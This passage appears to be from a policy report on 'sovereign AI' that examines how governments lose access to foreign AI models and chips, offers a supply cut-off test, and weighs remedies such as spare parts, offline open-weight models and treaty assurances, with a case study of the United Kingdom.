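A government caused the second withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that on June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly learned of a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users got the more widely used model back on July 1. The French president warned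 that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

A French company with its own servers would have kept its chips throughout those 19 days but still lost access to the models, because Anthropic does not let customers run them on their own machines. Owning chips helps in such a case only if the company has another model ready to run on them.

In the third kind of withdrawal, the computing capacity arrives late or not at all. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project on its own initiative, and that US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

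### The cut-off test

A buyer can test whether a "sovereign" site is under local control by listing what the site needs from outside, who could cut off each supply, and how long the site would keep working without it.

| Supply | Who could stop it | Effect on the site | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip designer, factory, their governments | Runs on, but falls behind | Age of the chips and date of the next order |
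| Software updates | Chip designer, cloud software company | Becomes less secure, or stops when a licence expires | Licence terms and local copies |
| Repairs | Server maker | Shrinks as parts fail | Spare parts and staff who can fit them |
| Remote administration | Foreign operator | Can stop at once | Who holds the passwords |
| Cloud service | Cloud company | Can stop at once if logins depend on it | Result of a disconnection test |
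| Finance | Lender or investor | Runs until the cash reserve is gone | Months of reserve, and the lender's rights |

If the site can run for a time $T_i$ after losing supply $i$, and it loses all of them at once, it lasts only as long as the shortest of those times:

$$T = \min_i T_i$$

Suppose a ministry owns 1,000 chips and needs 700 of them for essential services. If 5% of the remaining chips fail each year and it cannot replace any, it will have enough for about seven years. It has enough cash to operate for six months. But its software licence has to contact a foreign server every 30 days, so the site could run for at most 30 days without that contact. A licence that works offline would extend this limit to six months, but buying more spare chips would not extend it.

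Estimating how long machines can go without software updates takes some judgement. They may run unpatched for years, but a ministry with sensitive records might have to take them off the internet as soon as someone finds a serious flaw. The repair calculation is optimistic, since one broken network switch can disable more chips than a year of ordinary failures.

Sellers increasingly promise that their systems can run without outside help. Microsoft (2026) offers a private cloud that can run large models on Nvidia GPUs with no outside connection, though it expects to provide the updates and support. european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* describes a German service that keeps working without software updates in a crisis. A buyer should get such a promise in writing, including how many days the system can run a specified workload on its own.

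It should then disconnect the site and see what happens. CISPE, a trade group for European cloud companies, welcomed Microsoft's offline system and planned to test it, according to TechRadar's *European users can now run a fully disconnected Azure Local service*. Governments could also rehearse losing foreign suppliers in the crisis exercises they already hold. In France, 1,263 organisations took part in one cyber-crisis exercise in 2025, according to the *Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026) from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

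### What each remedy costs and leaves exposed

| Remedy | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic operator | Higher running costs, often fewer services | Updates, repairs and new chips |
| Several chip families | Rewriting and testing software for each | Shared factories and, often, the same export law |
| Spare parts | About $3 million for 100 spare chips | Updates and newer generations |
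| Tested offline running | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national system | New chips and better models |
| Treaty assurances | Political concessions | A later government that breaks them |

**Domestic operator.** Meinhardt and colleagues sort sovereign clouds into three tiers. In the first, a US hyperscaler runs the service but gives the customer extra controls, such as encryption keys that the customer keeps elsewhere. These controls can stop the hyperscaler from reading the data, but not from closing the account. Microsoft and Amazon promise to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies they think such an order could bind them.

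In the second tier, a local company operates the hyperscaler's technology. The French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* names two partners, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, which is a subsidiary of the software company SAP. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate machines and EU-resident staff, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so US law can reach it more easily. Systems in the third tier have no connection to the hyperscaler.

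S3NS has earned SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security qualification, which requires legal protection against non-European laws. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains that S3NS first quarantines every Google update. Quarantine can catch a harmful update, but it does not help if updates stop. Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* argues that a service built on foreign software would then become steadily more outdated and less secure. Scaleway is right about this, though it sells a competing French cloud. A joint statement by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI (2025) and the BSI, treats confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure as distinct risks, and a domestic operator helps least with availability.

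A buyer that can use AMD's or Intel's chips is protected if Nvidia refuses to sell, but all three are US companies subject to the same export law. Using Chinese chips would make the buyer less exposed to decisions by the US government but more exposed to decisions by the Chinese government.

**Spare parts** are the cheapest remedy and the easiest to plan. At the failure rate in the ministry's example, 100 spare chips would keep all 1,000 running for two years. The money is wasted if nothing goes wrong, and the spares age in storage.

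The remedy of running AI offline, with tests to confirm that it works, requires a model as well as chips. The simplest choice is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Nvidia's GB200 costs $33,000 to $42,000, so 64 of them would cost between $2.1 million and $2.7 million, excluding servers and a building. Woodward and Rogoyski give a much higher estimate, tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, for a system that could serve a whole government and its critical infrastructure.

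They advise governments to store the model's weights locally, because a download site can close as easily as a cloud service. In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The fallback model may also be weaker than the one it replaces. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading US models completed 28.5. That gap matters much more to an agency that wants the model for cyber defence than to one that needs to summarise tax forms.

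Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate treaty assurances that include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access ends. States usually have to make political concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Such promises are hard to trust completely. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, an ally for decades, still built its own system, Galileo. But a treaty is the only one of the five remedies that can secure new chips from abroad, so a country that expects to keep buying them needs one even if it has a large stockpile.

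### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has strong AI researchers and respected security agencies but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind began in London, but Alphabet owns it. The country's public supercomputers do well on part of the cut-off test because British universities run them and no foreign cloud company can close their accounts.

They would also provide a fallback. In theory, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips are enough for 85 groups of 64, each running its own copy of a model like Kimi K3. Using them all this way would displace all the research on the machine, and setting up a real system would take time. But it suggests that Britain could keep an AI service for essential government work running without US permission if it had already stored the model's weights and practised the switch.

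Isambard-AI is much smaller than the clusters used for frontier training. Woodward and Rogoyski put its power demand at about 5 megawatts and a single frontier training cluster's at 25 to 35 times as much. Britain's public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaflops within a year of January 2025, and the government plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, but frontier clusters will also be far larger by then. A group of British companies is training a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI. That model would at least remove the dependence on foreign weights.

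When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, British users lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. Their conclusion is convincing for frontier models, which Britain cannot build or force anyone to supply, but less so for hardware, where spare parts, offline licences and regular disconnection tests would all help without anyone's agreement. In negotiations, Britain can also offer the work of its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and assessed Kimi K3 with a US government centre.

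### Selling sovereignty

Nvidia has done more than any other company to popularise the phrase "sovereign AI", and reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI sales. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found "AI factories", Nvidia's ready-made AI data centres, in 25 countries. Nvidia usually partners with a national telecoms company, and promotes the data centres by saying that locally hosted work stays beyond the reach of foreign authorities. But US export conditions apply to advanced Nvidia chips wherever they are, which limits that protection.

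In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue that companies that sell sovereignty also get to define it. They compare sovereignty deals to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, in which Middle Eastern governments gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land and lost some control of their own territory. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies are selling a resource rather than buying one. In one respect, the AI buyer's position is worse. The oil was still in the ground when governments eventually nationalised it, whereas the chips in a nationalised Nvidia cluster would be outdated within a few years.

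Investment patterns support the critics. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that leaves Amazon's cloud for its own Nvidia data centre has mostly replaced one US supplier with another.

Defenders of these projects reply that partial control is worth having. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the products keep sensitive records in the country and give some local developers their first access to GPUs. (Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though the study is unflattering to those companies.) Portulans Institute argues that a government needs some compute to back its AI rules, because if the country has no fallback, a foreign supplier can ignore the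 rules when they matter most.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that states may also seek sovereignty in some layers of AI and accept dependence in others, and that adopting AI quickly can be worth more to a country behind the frontier. Full local control is expensive, and S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* warns that privately run systems may offer fewer services than a hyperscaler. Local projects can also fail. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other major setbacks in 12% of the projects they studied, and in 30% of those in Malaysia.

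The critics are right about the label, and the defenders are right that partial independence can be useful. Its usefulness depends on how many days services keep running in the cut-off test. A government that can keep its hospitals and payment systems running for six months can refuse bad terms while it looks for another supplier, whereas one whose services would stop the same afternoon has to accept whatever the supplier offers.
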